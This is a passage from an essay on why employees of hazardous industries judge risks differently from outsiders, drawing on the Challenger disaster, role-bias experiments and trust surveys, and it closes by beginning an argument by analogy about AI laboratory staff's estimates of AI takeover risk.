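The evidence strongly favours the engineers. Feynman reports that the range safety officer, Louis Ullian, examined almost 2,900 earlier rocket flights and counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Each shuttle also had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure. The shuttle flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the shuttle. If management's figure had been correct, the chance of losing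 two or more would have been about one in a million.

Before the accident, the shuttle's record was much less decisive. It had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the true risk was 1 in 100, and nearly 100% if it was 1 in 100,000. The successful flights were therefore only slight evidence for management's figure, but managers treated them as strong evidence. Feynman writes that reviewers often accepted a known fault because the shuttle had flown with it before.

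The clearest example is the O-rings, the rubber booster seals whose failure destroyed Challenger. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when it was cut to a depth of its full radius. Officials concluded that there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had never intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant something had gone wrong. Nobody understood the cause well enough to rule out erosion three times as bad on the next flight.

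The standards for the main engines weakened in a similar way. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, NASA set the limit on running time at the point where inspectors had already found a crack. Some argued that this was still safe because only a complete fracture should count as a failure, a definition under which no engine had failed.

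The case doesn't fit any explanation that treats the employer as a single influence. NASA's engineers and managers had all chosen to work there, so selection into the organisation can't explain why they disagreed. Selection within it might, if NASA promoted people who were optimistic about schedules. Similarly, the managers may have been socialised by other managers, but a single NASA culture can't have given everyone the same estimate.

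The engineers knew more about the hardware and gave higher risk estimates than the managers, which counts against the idea that people who know more worry less. Knowledge could still explain the gap if the managers didn't know what the engineers knew. Feynman offers this as one of two possibilities. Management may have sincerely believed its figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with its own engineers.

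Feynman also suggested that management wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding. He couldn't tell whether the managers knew the figure was too low, which would be misrepresentation, or had come to believe it because they needed it to be true, which would be motivated reasoning. He did notice that standards slipped when engineering couldn't keep up with the launch schedule, and that the arguments for relaxing them often seemed logical, as one would expect motivated reasoning to seem to the people doing it.

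However, the engineers' salaries also depended on the shuttle, so a financial stake evidently isn't enough to produce a low estimate. The managers may have given lower estimates because they were responsible for the schedule and the budget. Sjöberg similarly distinguishes experts who act as protectors, warning people about risks, from promoters, who are often concerned about the economic cost of reducing risks too drastically. An employer can have both on its staff, and they may disagree more with each other than with their counterparts elsewhere. Nobody recorded the managers' and engineers' political or moral views, so the case can't show whether prior values explain the difference.

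Several explanations may also have operated in sequence. Pressure to launch could have led a few people to reason their way to a weaker standard. Engineers who arrived later would then have learned it as normal practice, with no personal motive to accept it. In a survey of those newer staff, the belief would look like a product of socialisation, although it had started as motivated reasoning.

Shuttle software had a much better record under the same management. An independent group tested the programs as an adversary of the team that wrote them, and treated any error it found as very serious. Feynman found no gradual lowering of standards there, although managers had suggested cutting back the tests. This may be partly because software is easier to test repeatedly than a rocket booster. But the contrast suggests that an organisation's procedures for finding faults can matter as much as its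 incentive to overlook them.

NASA is a single case, and investigators looked at it closely only because it had failed. But a similar division seems to have existed in nuclear power. In the early 1970s, the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the US Atomic Energy Commission over reactor safety. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Ford, 2019) includes a recollection of the challengers' surprise that many staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the National Reactor Testing Station held views close to their own and far from the Commission's official position.

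This account comes from the Commission's opponents, who had good reason to emphasise support from its staff, and it gives no count of the staff who agreed with the Commission. Still, it is another reason not to infer employees' views from their organisation's public statements.

### How to separate selection from socialisation

No published study appears to have measured scientists' judgements of a risk before they joined an employer and again afterwards. The surveys of nuclear scientists and toxicologists covered people who already had their jobs, and the Swedish students were years away from theirs. Surveying students and then surveying them again once they had jobs would not be especially complicated.

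Researchers could recruit doctoral students in nuclear engineering or toxicology a year or two before they apply for jobs. Each student would rate several hazards, estimate probabilities for some of them, take a test of relevant knowledge and answer questions about values. The researchers would repeat the questionnaire every year, including with anyone who changed employer or left the field. The table uses invented numbers to show what they might find after three years, on a risk scale from 0 to 10.

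| Group | Before applying | Three years into the job | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined industry | 4.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Went elsewhere | 5.5 | 5.4 | −0.1 |

A survey at the end of the three years would find a gap of 1.4 points. Of this, 1.0 was present before anyone applied, so the employer can't have caused it, and selection or prior values must be responsible. The other 0.4 appeared afterwards and could be due to socialisation, motivated reasoning or better knowledge.

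The sample would not need to be enormous. If individuals' ratings typically change by about 1.5 points in either direction over the period, around 220 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points between the groups. The researchers would need to recruit more, because some people would stop replying, and try hard to keep in touch with those who resign. Otherwise they would recreate the problem of the veterans who seem less worried only because their worried colleagues have left.

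This design assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had taken a job. That might be false, because students who plan to work in industry may already be growing less worried before they apply. A better comparison group would be people who applied for the same industry jobs and narrowly missed an offer, since their views were presumably changing in a similar way. If risk ratings fall only among the successful applicants, the job is the likely cause.

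Telling the remaining explanations apart would require more detailed data. If better knowledge is responsible, ratings should fall mostly among recruits whose test scores improve, and only for the hazards they have learned about. If socialisation is responsible, recruits' ratings should move toward their own team's average, so those who join a worried team should become more worried. If motivated reasoning is responsible, an employee's ratings should change when her stake changes, for example when she receives or sells shares, even if her colleagues and her knowledge stay the same.

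## Experiments that assign people to a side

An experiment is faster than following recruits for years, and it lets the researcher, not the recruits, choose who works where. If a coin toss decides who works for the prosecution and who for the defence, people who already think offenders are dangerous are equally likely to end up on either side, as are conservatives, older people and anyone else whose views might differ. Neither selection nor prior values can then produce a systematic gap between the sides. Chance can still produce a gap, but statisticians can calculate its typical size, which is about 0.2 standard deviations with 54 people on each side.

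Giving both sides the same documents also rules out the explanation that one side knew more. When the truth is unknown, a single prediction can't be shown to be biased. But if two randomly formed groups make systematically different predictions, at least one group must be wrong, as Spamann (2020) points out in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*. The toxicologist surveys couldn't support that conclusion because they didn't use random assignment.

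### Forensic experts with an imaginary client

In some US states, a court can keep a sex offender confined after his sentence if it considers him dangerous enough, and each side may hire a psychologist to assess him. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, describe real cases in which the state's experts gave offenders much higher psychopathy scores than the defence's experts did. But the difference may arise because lawyers hire experts who tend to give the scores they want.

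To rule this out, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. They deceived some into believing the prosecution had hired them and others into believing the defence had. As part of the deception, the experts met a real lawyer, according to UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has* (2013) adds that the experts heard hints of future work, and that the researchers discarded the data of four people who became suspicious.

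Experts on the prosecution side tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, more than four times what luck would typically produce if the groups were equal in size. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. This was the most extreme of several comparisons, however, and the size of the gap depended on the instrument:

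- **Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R).** The expert gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 traits, some of which are matters of impression, such as whether the offender is "glib". Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that prosecution experts scored offenders about three points higher in three of the four cases.
- **Static-99R.** The expert mostly records facts, such as the offender's age and previous convictions. The gap was smaller and reached statistical significance in only one of the four cases.

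PCL-R scores probably moved more because the test leaves more to the expert's judgement. An expert who hesitates between 1 and 2 on three traits and chooses 2 each time adds three points without recording anything clearly false. There is little room to do this when recording a man's age. The difference fits the earlier suggestion that an employer's influence is greatest where scientists have to rely most on judgement.

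The experiment doesn't show which part of the client relationship mattered. The experts had a side, a personal contact and the prospect of more work, and any of these could have influenced them. They also believed they were scoring for a client, so their scores might not have reflected their private opinions.

### Reading the case before or after taking a side

Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer investigated when such a bias arises in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Their participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. Each participant guessed how much the judge had awarded ($30,560) and earned a bonus if the guess was within $5,000. They then negotiated in pairs, one as the motorcyclist and the other as the driver, and paid mounting legal fees until they settled.

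Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony. The others learned theirs just before negotiating, after they had read it and made their guesses. Both groups therefore negotiated with the same information and the same reasons to bargain hard, but the pairs who learned their roles first more often failed to settle. The order should not have mattered if people read evidence neutrally and became partisan only when money was at stake. The result suggests that being assigned a side influences which facts seem important during the first reading, and that people who have read neutrally don't fully revise their conclusions when they are later assigned one.

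However, the second group had also written down a neutral estimate before learning their roles, which may have restrained them as much as the neutral reading did. According to Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the hypothesis is that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate, which covers both possibilities.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role first again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. The replication is weak support for the order effect, although Hippel and Hoeppner call it a success, partly because the way participants weighed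 the legal arguments accounted for the lower settlement rate.

The gap in predictions between the two sides has more support. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students, who already knew their roles, the same lawsuit to read. Without further instructions, students playing the motorcyclist predicted an award about $21,800 higher than those playing the driver, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Among participants who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was about $4,700 and 4% of pairs failed to settle. The students could evidently recognise the other side's good points but tended not to look for them unless prompted.

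A general warning seems to have much less effect. Spamann had law students argue a real insider trading case in class and then predict the winner. More than half of those assigned to the government predicted a government win, compared with less than a fifth of those assigned to the defendant. Before they answered, he reminded some students that they were no longer advocates and that he wanted a neutral opinion, but this had no detectable effect on their predictions.

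### Whether people believe the figures they give

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on whether people who give a biased figure know that it is biased. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, a significant difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

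The auditors' own valuations also favoured the company slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper reports a p-value of 0.081, although its test statistic implies one below 0.05. The group averages and standard deviations imply about 0.07, so the difference does appear to be non-significant. The bias may have been unusually small because the auditors were on their guard against it. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after a criminal conviction.

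Moore and colleagues tested private belief with members of the public, not with the auditors. These participants acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. In the second experiment, 56 agents gave their clients a public valuation and then gave the experimenter a private one. For the private valuation, they were told to be as impartial as possible and offered an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The third experiment repeated this with another 56 agents, all on a fixed fee.

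| Average private valuation | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agents | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Buyer's agents | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Gap | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Gap that agents thought their roles had caused | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |

The agents knew that their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. In the third experiment, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right. They mostly seem to have believed their own numbers, but three dollars may have been too little to make them think again, and some may have wanted their private answer to match the public one they had just given.

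The agents had also seen their client's valuation before giving their own, and the two were correlated (0.63). The gap between sides remained after the researchers controlled for the client's figure, but some of the influence may have been much like that of a colleague, as when an engineer hears her manager's estimate before making her own.

Money seems to have been unnecessary for bias, since the agents in the third experiment gained nothing by favouring their clients. Whether money makes no difference is much less clear. In the second experiment, some agents had a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some could hope for future business. The researchers found no significant difference in bias between these groups, but there were only about nine agents for each combination of side and payment. A change in payment would have had to widen or narrow the gap between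 the sides by roughly $8 million, as much as the whole average gap, to stand out clearly.

Motivated reasoning driven by salary doesn't quite explain these results. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias", because the bias can outlast any reason to favour a side. In *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2012), Engel and Glöckner had people act for the prosecution or the defence, then asked them to predict the court's ruling after their role had ended. The predictions still favoured their old side, even with a substantial reward for accuracy. Once people have fitted the evidence into a coherent story, a new incentive may not be enough to make them revise it.

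### Why sponsored drug trials are different evidence

People often cite research on drug company funding as proof that money changes scientists' judgement. The best-known summary is a Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017). It found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable efficacy results and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

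A company can produce this association between funding and published papers without changing any scientist's mind. It can compare its drug with a weak alternative, measure the outcome most likely to improve or leave disappointing trials unpublished. Suppose a company runs 100 trials and 50 favour its drug. If it publishes all 50 of those and 30 of the others, 62.5% of its published trials will be favourable. That is 25% higher than the 50% among all its trials, and close to the review's figure, even if every investigator reported each trial accurately. Some of the companies' success may also be legitimate, if they pay for large trials only when earlier results look promising.

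An author's beliefs can influence the conclusions more, because the author has to decide what the results mean. But an author can write an optimistic conclusion without believing it, and the sponsor may have helped to write it. The review is therefore strong evidence that readers should be careful with sponsored research, but weak evidence about how an industry scientist would answer an anonymous survey.

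### From an hour in a role to years in a job

The experiments show that being assigned to a side can influence judgement, even among experienced professionals. The survey gap between industry and academic toxicologists on the animal cancer statement converts to between about 0.2 and 0.7 standard deviations, which is similar to the effect of 0.4 among the auditors. An employer could therefore plausibly cause a gap of that size, although selection could too.

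The effect may be smaller in an ordinary job for several reasons. The experiments gave people a client or an opponent, while a company toxicologist may have a manager who wants to know whether a product is dangerous before customers find out. Moore and colleagues deliberately chose accounting problems without clear answers, and much of a scientist's work is less ambiguous. Scientists can also lose their reputations over a bad mistake, while no participant in these experiments faced a penalty for fraud.

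A longer time in the role may not strengthen the bias either. In one semester, Spamann's students learned their side five days before the argument, and in the others about half an hour before. The gap between sides was larger in the groups with less time. This is only weak evidence, because he didn't assign the timing at random and the students with five days also had much longer reading materials. He also cites a study of law students who had typically spent over 30 hours on a case over several weeks and still favoured their own side.

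Other features of a career could make the effect larger. Both sides in these experiments read the same file, while an employee also chooses what to read and learns much from colleagues. She may have defended the technology in public many times. Participants who had given just one public valuation found it hard to give an impartial private one, and changing her mind after ten years would be more embarrassing than revising a single valuation.

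Experience corrects a bias only if people find out that they were wrong. Babcock and colleagues argue that even lawyers who lose at trial can blame the judge instead of their own prediction. They also found that telling participants about the bias didn't reduce it, because participants expected their opponent to be biased but not themselves. Engineers who judge the risk of a rare accident usually get even less feedback than lawyers. The shuttle, for example, flew safely 24 times before the Challenger accident.

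Lasting role-induced bias also makes studies of people who leave harder to interpret. Engel and Glöckner's participants continued to favour a side they no longer represented, so an engineer's job may have caused her risk estimate even if the estimate stays the same after she sells her shares.

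## Trust in those who manage a hazard and the risk people see

An engineer at a nuclear plant gets to know the people who run it. If she comes to trust them, she may think an accident is unlikely even if she reads the technical evidence the same way an outsider would. Trust could help explain why perceived risk varies with employer, whether the job creates that trust or people who already trust the industry are more likely to join it.

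Most research on this subject concerns the public, and nuclear waste was an early case. In *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991) examined the overwhelming political opposition to the US Department of Energy's programme for disposing of high-level waste. They traced it to images of dread that dated back to the discovery of radioactivity and that nuclear weapons had made real. The mishandling of waste at military weapons plants had also contributed to "a profound state of distrust". They didn't expect the distrust to fade quickly, and suggested postponing the permanent repository and storing the waste on site in dry casks to gain time.

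In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic applied the idea to conflicts over hazards in general. He argued that these conflicts come less from public ignorance or irrationality than from a highly participatory democracy, in which technological and social changes systematically destroy trust. In his 1993 research on nuclear energy, negative events affected people's self-reported trust much more than positive ones, which suggested that trust is easier to lose than to gain. But in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) describe a continuing debate about whether trust is so fragile. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) objects that Slovic's evidence on the loss of trust consisted of students' ideas about how trust works, which naturally agreed with common sense.

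Losing trust faster than one gains it can also be reasonable. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of a serious leak each year and a careless one has a 10% chance, and a resident thinks her local company is equally likely to be either. After a year without a leak, she should raise her probability that the company is careful from 50% to 52%. After a year with a leak, she should lower it to 9%, and it would take about 24 years without another leak to return to 50%. Bearth and Siegrist (2021), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, similarly question the habit of treating low public trust as a deficit. People who distrust an agency that has mishandled waste may be responding to its record.

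### Good intentions and competence

*Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines social trust as willingness to rely on those responsible for managing technology, the environment, medicine or other matters of public health and safety. People can lack this willingness for different reasons. One resident may believe that a waste site's managers want to protect the town, but doubt that anyone can keep a container sealed for thousands of years. Her neighbour may think the managers are excellent engineers who would hide a leak. Both might rate the site as very risky, but an independent inspector with the power to publish findings would reassure only the neighbour.

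Surveys can measure trust in competence and trust in good intentions separately. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) measured trust in competence by asking people how much confidence they had in the authorities regulating a hazard, and trust in good intentions by asking how motivated they thought the authorities were to prevent negative consequences. Answers to such questions correlate strongly, so researchers have found it hard to tell which kind of trust matters more.

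Employees have better evidence than the public on both points. An engineer may have seen her manager delay a launch to replace a doubtful part, or ignore a warning. Her trust could then be a legitimate reason for her risk estimate, since the chance of an accident depends on how well people run the equipment.

### Trust and perceived risk in the 1991 report

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues asked the scientists and members of the public in their Colorado and New Mexico surveys to imagine that the nation had just made a controversial decision about chemical and nuclear waste. Respondents rated how much they would trust statements by seven kinds of people, from 1 (not at all trustworthy) to 10 (completely trustworthy). The researchers chose the seven by checking who had testified at five years of congressional hearings. The table gives the average scores.

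| Whose statements | Public | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| University research scientists | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Spokespersons for national environmental groups | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Scientists at US national laboratories | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Spokespersons for the Environmental Protection Agency | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Spokespersons for the Department of Energy | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Spokespersons for nuclear power plants | 3.9 | 3.8 |
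| Spokespersons for chemical companies | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The question mixes the two kinds of trust, since someone may doubt a statement because the speaker might be lying or might be wrong. It also compares scientists with spokespersons, whose job is to defend an organisation. If the researchers had asked about engineers at nuclear plants, the scores might well have been higher.

The scientists trusted nuclear plant spokespersons no more than the public did, so trust in these spokespersons can't explain why the scientists saw less risk in nuclear waste. The scientists did trust the national laboratories more than the public did, and environmental groups less.

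Jenkins-Smith and colleagues then used regression to estimate how the public's trust related to its risk ratings for the four stages of nuclear waste. Each figure below is the change in a person's rating associated with one extra point of trust in a given group, with the other trust scores held fixed. Since a rating of 5 meant "no risk", a positive figure means less perceived risk.

| Stage | Nuclear plant spokespersons | National laboratory scientists | Environmental groups | Variation explained |
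|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production of nuclear energy | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 11% |
| Temporary storage | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 6% |
| Transport | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.08 | 10% |
| Permanent storage | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 10% |

At 0.09 per point, someone who rated their trust in plant spokespersons at 10 would see 0.81 points less risk than someone who rated it at 1. That is about as large as the gap between the scientists and the public. But most people's trust scores were closer together. Two people one standard deviation apart in trust (2.6 points) would differ by only 0.23 points on the risk scale. Even the best of the four models explained only 11% of the variation in risk ratings, so knowing a person's trust scores would reduce the typical error in guessing their rating by about 6%.

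The scientists trusted laboratory scientists 1.5 points more than the public did, and environmental groups 0.9 points less. At the rates in the table, these differences in trust would account for 0.12 to 0.16 points of the gap in perceived risk between the scientists and the public, or at most a fifth of it.

Trust in environmental groups was associated with higher perceived risk, so trust does not in itself make people see less risk. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues suggest that people may take their view of a risk from groups they trust. People may also trust groups that already share their view.

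More surprisingly, trust in the Department of Energy had no detectable association with perceived risk, although the department was responsible for much of the waste. This seems to conflict with Slovic and colleagues' argument about the department's disposal programme. One possible reason for the missing association is that people who trusted the department also tended to trust nuclear plants and chemical companies. When two trust scores are correlated in this way, a regression may assign an association they share to only one of them.

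### Why trust dropped out for the public

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues also tested trust in a larger model that included environmental beliefs, values, knowledge of radiation, media use, age, income and education. For the public, none of the trust scores was still detectably associated with perceived risk. For the scientists, only trust in nuclear plant spokespersons was. A scientist with one standard deviation more of this trust saw 0.153 standard deviations less risk, other things equal. Given the spread of the scientists' answers, this is roughly 0.06 points less perceived risk for each point of trust, within the range that the simpler model gave for the public.

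Trust may still affect how much risk the public sees, because these controls could hide its role just as they could hide an employer's. Some of the beliefs in the larger model probably influence both trust and perceived risk, but others may result from trust.

For example, the model includes whether people believe that pollution, global warming, ozone depletion and other problems have brought the world close to environmental disaster. People who believed this trusted nuclear plant spokespersons less and saw more risk in nuclear waste. Controlling for this belief makes sense because trust in a nuclear plant is unlikely to make someone worry less about the ozone layer.

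The belief that existing technology can reduce the risks of nuclear waste to acceptable levels is different, because few laypeople can check it for themselves. Many who believe it presumably do so because they trust the people who told them. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues write that their model excludes "spurious and indirect relationships", so it would leave out any effect that trust has on perceived risk through this belief.

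Suppose that one standard deviation more trust lowers perceived risk by 0.20 standard deviations, and that 0.15 of this happens because trusting people believe that the technology works. Controlling for this belief would leave only 0.05. The smallest significant coefficient in the model for the public was 0.059, so trust would appear to have no effect.

Scientists' trust may have remained in the model because they rely on it for something else. A chemist may be able to judge whether a waste container would work if the operators followed the instructions, but she still has to decide whether they will. This is speculation, and the difference between the two groups could be partly due to chance or to the less careful answers people tend to give by telephone.

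These figures also limit how much trust could contribute to a difference between employers. If scientists in federal organisations trusted plant spokespersons two points more than university scientists did, they would see about 0.12 points less risk. The 1990 survey could only just have detected a gap of that size. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues don't report trust by employer, so the actual difference could be larger or smaller. Trust in people whom scientists know personally might matter more than trust in a spokesperson.

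### Does trust lower perceived risk?

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues warn that an association between trust and perceived risk doesn't show that one causes the other. This affects what to expect from the recommendation in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* to give the public a larger part in assessing and deciding about risks, partly to make decisions more legitimate. If trust lowers perceived risk, a company or agency that earned more trust this way would also reduce people's fear. If it doesn't, participation might still be fairer, but people would remain just as worried.

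Intuitively, trust should affect how people see a risk. Someone who can't inspect a reactor has to rely on those who can, so her opinion of them is likely to affect her opinion of the reactor. Some studies also show that trust precedes people's views of a risk. Pauer and colleagues cite research by Visschers and Siegrist in which people's trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident predicted how they responded to the risk afterwards. *Political trust as a coping-mechanism for economic risks* reports a similar result from panel data, gathered through repeated surveys of the same people. Political trust reduced the economic risks they perceived, especially among strong supporters of the welfare state.

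Timing helps to rule out the possibility that perceived risk lowered trust, but something older could still have affected both trust and perceived risk. A person who has always liked nuclear power, for example, may have trusted its managers before Fukushima and stayed calm afterwards. The panel study's statistical models are better suited to this problem, but that study examined the risk of losing one's job, which is very different from the risk of a nuclear accident.

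Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, argue for such a common cause. They used three datasets on the British public's views of genetically modified (GM) food to compare two models. In the first, trust in regulators determines how acceptable people find the food. In the second, people's general opinion of GM food shapes their answers about trust, risk and benefit. The results favoured the second model. Affect, meaning how good or bad the subject makes people feel, accounted for much of the variation shared by their answers about risk, benefit, trust and acceptability.

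This seriously challenges the idea that trust lowers perceived risk, but a survey of this kind can't settle the question. Suppose people's general attitude to GM food has a correlation of 0.55 with trust and −0.55 with perceived risk. If the attitude causes both, trust and perceived risk will have a correlation of 0.55 × −0.55, or about −0.30. If trust in regulators instead creates the attitude, which then lowers perceived risk, the correlation will be the same. In both cases it disappears when researchers control for the attitude, so the two explanations fit the data equally well. Yet raising trust by one standard deviation would lower perceived risk by 0.3 standard deviations in the second case and have no effect in the first.

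According to Sjöberg, Viklund studied many hazards in four Western European countries and found that general trust, such as believing that most people are honest, predicted perceived risk better than trust in a particular hazard's managers did. This also counts against the idea that trust merely expresses an opinion of the technology, because someone's view of GM food or reactors is unlikely to determine whether they think strangers are honest. However, a relaxed temperament could produce both general trust and low risk ratings.

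Sjöberg thinks the subject has received too much attention. In *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust* (2001), he puts the typical correlation between trust and perceived risk at only about 0.3, or 9% of the variation. Siegrist found a stronger link in a 1999 study, which Sjöberg attributes to the study's method. Siegrist measured both trust and perceived risk by asking people how far they agreed with similar statements, and questions in the same format tend to produce related answers. Sjöberg reports that his own later study confirmed this suspicion.

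He also points to interviews that Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg conducted in two small Swedish communities after local referendums on nuclear waste. Voters had rejected further studies of whether their area could host a repository. Some of the people she interviewed didn't distrust the industry, the experts or the authorities, but still didn't want the waste.

Sjöberg's explanation is that people can trust experts and still think that science has limits. An honest and competent toxicologist can't warn anyone about an effect that nobody has discovered. In his data, the belief that a technology has unknown effects explained perceived risk better than trust did, for both the public and politicians. Experts on nuclear waste, by contrast, seemed to think that little in their field was unknown. They may have been right, since they knew the research, but people who have spent their careers on known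 problems could also underestimate unknown ones.

Sjöberg is probably right that trust explains only a modest part of perceived risk, but a correlation of 0.3 isn't negligible. With a correlation of that size, about 60% of people with above-average trust will see below-average risk, compared with 40% of people with below-average trust. If 30% of the variation in the answers on both trust and risk were noise, the true correlation would be about 0.43.

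Belief in unknown effects raises the same problem as belief in existing technology. A person who distrusts a chemical company may conclude that its products have effects it hasn't found or hasn't mentioned. A regression that included both beliefs would then attribute some of the influence of distrust to belief in unknown effects. The Swedish interviews are harder to explain this way, because the people interviewed could apparently separate distrust from belief in unknown effects. They may also have objected for reasons other than risk, such as the unfairness of taking the whole country's waste.

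### Whether experts need to rely on trust

If people rely on trust because they lack knowledge, trust should matter less to experts. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested the first part of this idea by having 91 people assess 25 hazards. They expected trust in the authorities to matter only for hazards about which people lacked knowledge, and the results agreed. The less people felt they knew about a hazard, the more closely their trust in the authorities was associated with low perceived risk and high perceived benefit.

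For scientists, this would mean trust matters most outside their own speciality. A corrosion engineer could judge a waste container herself but would have to trust others about the effects of low-dose radiation. Trust could then plausibly explain differences among the broad mix of scientists in the 1990 survey, but it would be a weaker explanation for differences among toxicologists asked about animal tests.

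The 1991 report offers little support for this. Scientists scored highest on its test of radiation knowledge, yet their trust in plant spokespersons was still associated with their ratings after the researchers controlled for other beliefs, while the public's trust was not. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the controls may have hidden more of trust's effect in one group than in the other.

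A much larger study has since contradicted Siegrist and Cvetkovich directly. Pauer and colleagues repeated their survey with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, including the original 25, and stated in advance how they would test the main prediction. People with more trust in the authorities' competence again saw less risk. But the association was slightly stronger among people who felt they knew more:

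| Self-rated knowledge | Change in perceived risk for one standard deviation more trust (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low (one standard deviation below average) | −0.15 |
| Average | −0.16 |
| High (one standard deviation above average) | −0.18 |

Trust had much the same association with perceived risk however much people thought they knew. The difference between low and high knowledge was statistically significant but tiny. The pattern also held when the researchers used only the original 25 hazards, and when they measured trust in the authorities' good intentions instead of their competence.

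Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a false positive from a small sample. With about 90 people, a correlation for a single hazard has a margin of error of around 0.2. They also suggest that people may now feel less need for the authorities' opinion because they can look up hazards online. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, though the first seems simpler.

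They then looked for something other than knowledge that might make people rely on trust. Trust predicted perceived risk a little better among people who felt they had little personal control over a hazard (−0.13) than among those who felt they had more (−0.10). This might suggest that a reactor operator depends less on trust than a resident of the nearby town. However, the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the difference is no larger than the one for knowledge.

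Neither study provides much evidence about real experts. The participants in the replication, whose average age was 27, were students in Germany and the Netherlands and paid online volunteers in the United States. They rated their own knowledge, which may differ from what they actually knew. In the replication, people who felt more knowledgeable tended to see more risk, while in the 1991 report, people who did better on a test about radiation saw less.

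Specialists may also depend on trust more than their knowledge suggests. Nobody understands every part of a nuclear plant, so an engineer who knows the pumps has to trust the people who designed the software. An expert on a hazard may also help manage it. Sjöberg reports that experts on nuclear technology saw much less risk in nuclear power than the public did, but about as much as the public in radon, a natural radioactive gas. Experts on food saw less risk than the public in some food hazards, but not in those outside their responsibility.

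This pattern could arise because experts trust their own work and their colleagues' work, because they know most about the areas they manage, or because they have a motive to think they manage those areas well. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask experts about a hazard they understand but someone else manages. For example, a reactor engineer could estimate the risk of the same reactor twice, once with her own company operating it and once with a company she distrusts. The difference between the two estimates would show how much her judgment of the risk depended on the operator.

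In a review of the research, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) concluded that trust matters more for some hazards and groups of people than for others. He also found that most of the studies are surveys, which provide limited information about cause, and called for more experiments. Researchers could give randomly chosen engineers evidence about a manager's honesty in something unrelated to safety, such as an expense claim, and then ask all the engineers in the study to estimate the probability of the same equipment failure. If evidence of dishonesty raised their estimates, trust would be at least part of the cause.

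## What these findings predict about employees of AI laboratories

Reactors, industrial chemicals and the space shuttle had all been in use for years when people disagreed about their risks. The AI risk that causes most argument is that systems more capable than humans could escape control and kill or permanently disempower everyone, which has never happened. To predict how employees of AI laboratories will judge that risk, one has to reason by analogy with older industries. The argument goes roughly like this:

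1. People who work in a hazardous industry tend to judge its risk lower than comparable outsiders do.
2. The job itself causes part of this difference.
3. Trust in the people who manage a hazard lowers the risk that people see in it.
4. AI laboratory staff trust the people who manage their laboratories.
5. Therefore, AI laboratory staff will give lower risk estimates than comparable outsiders.

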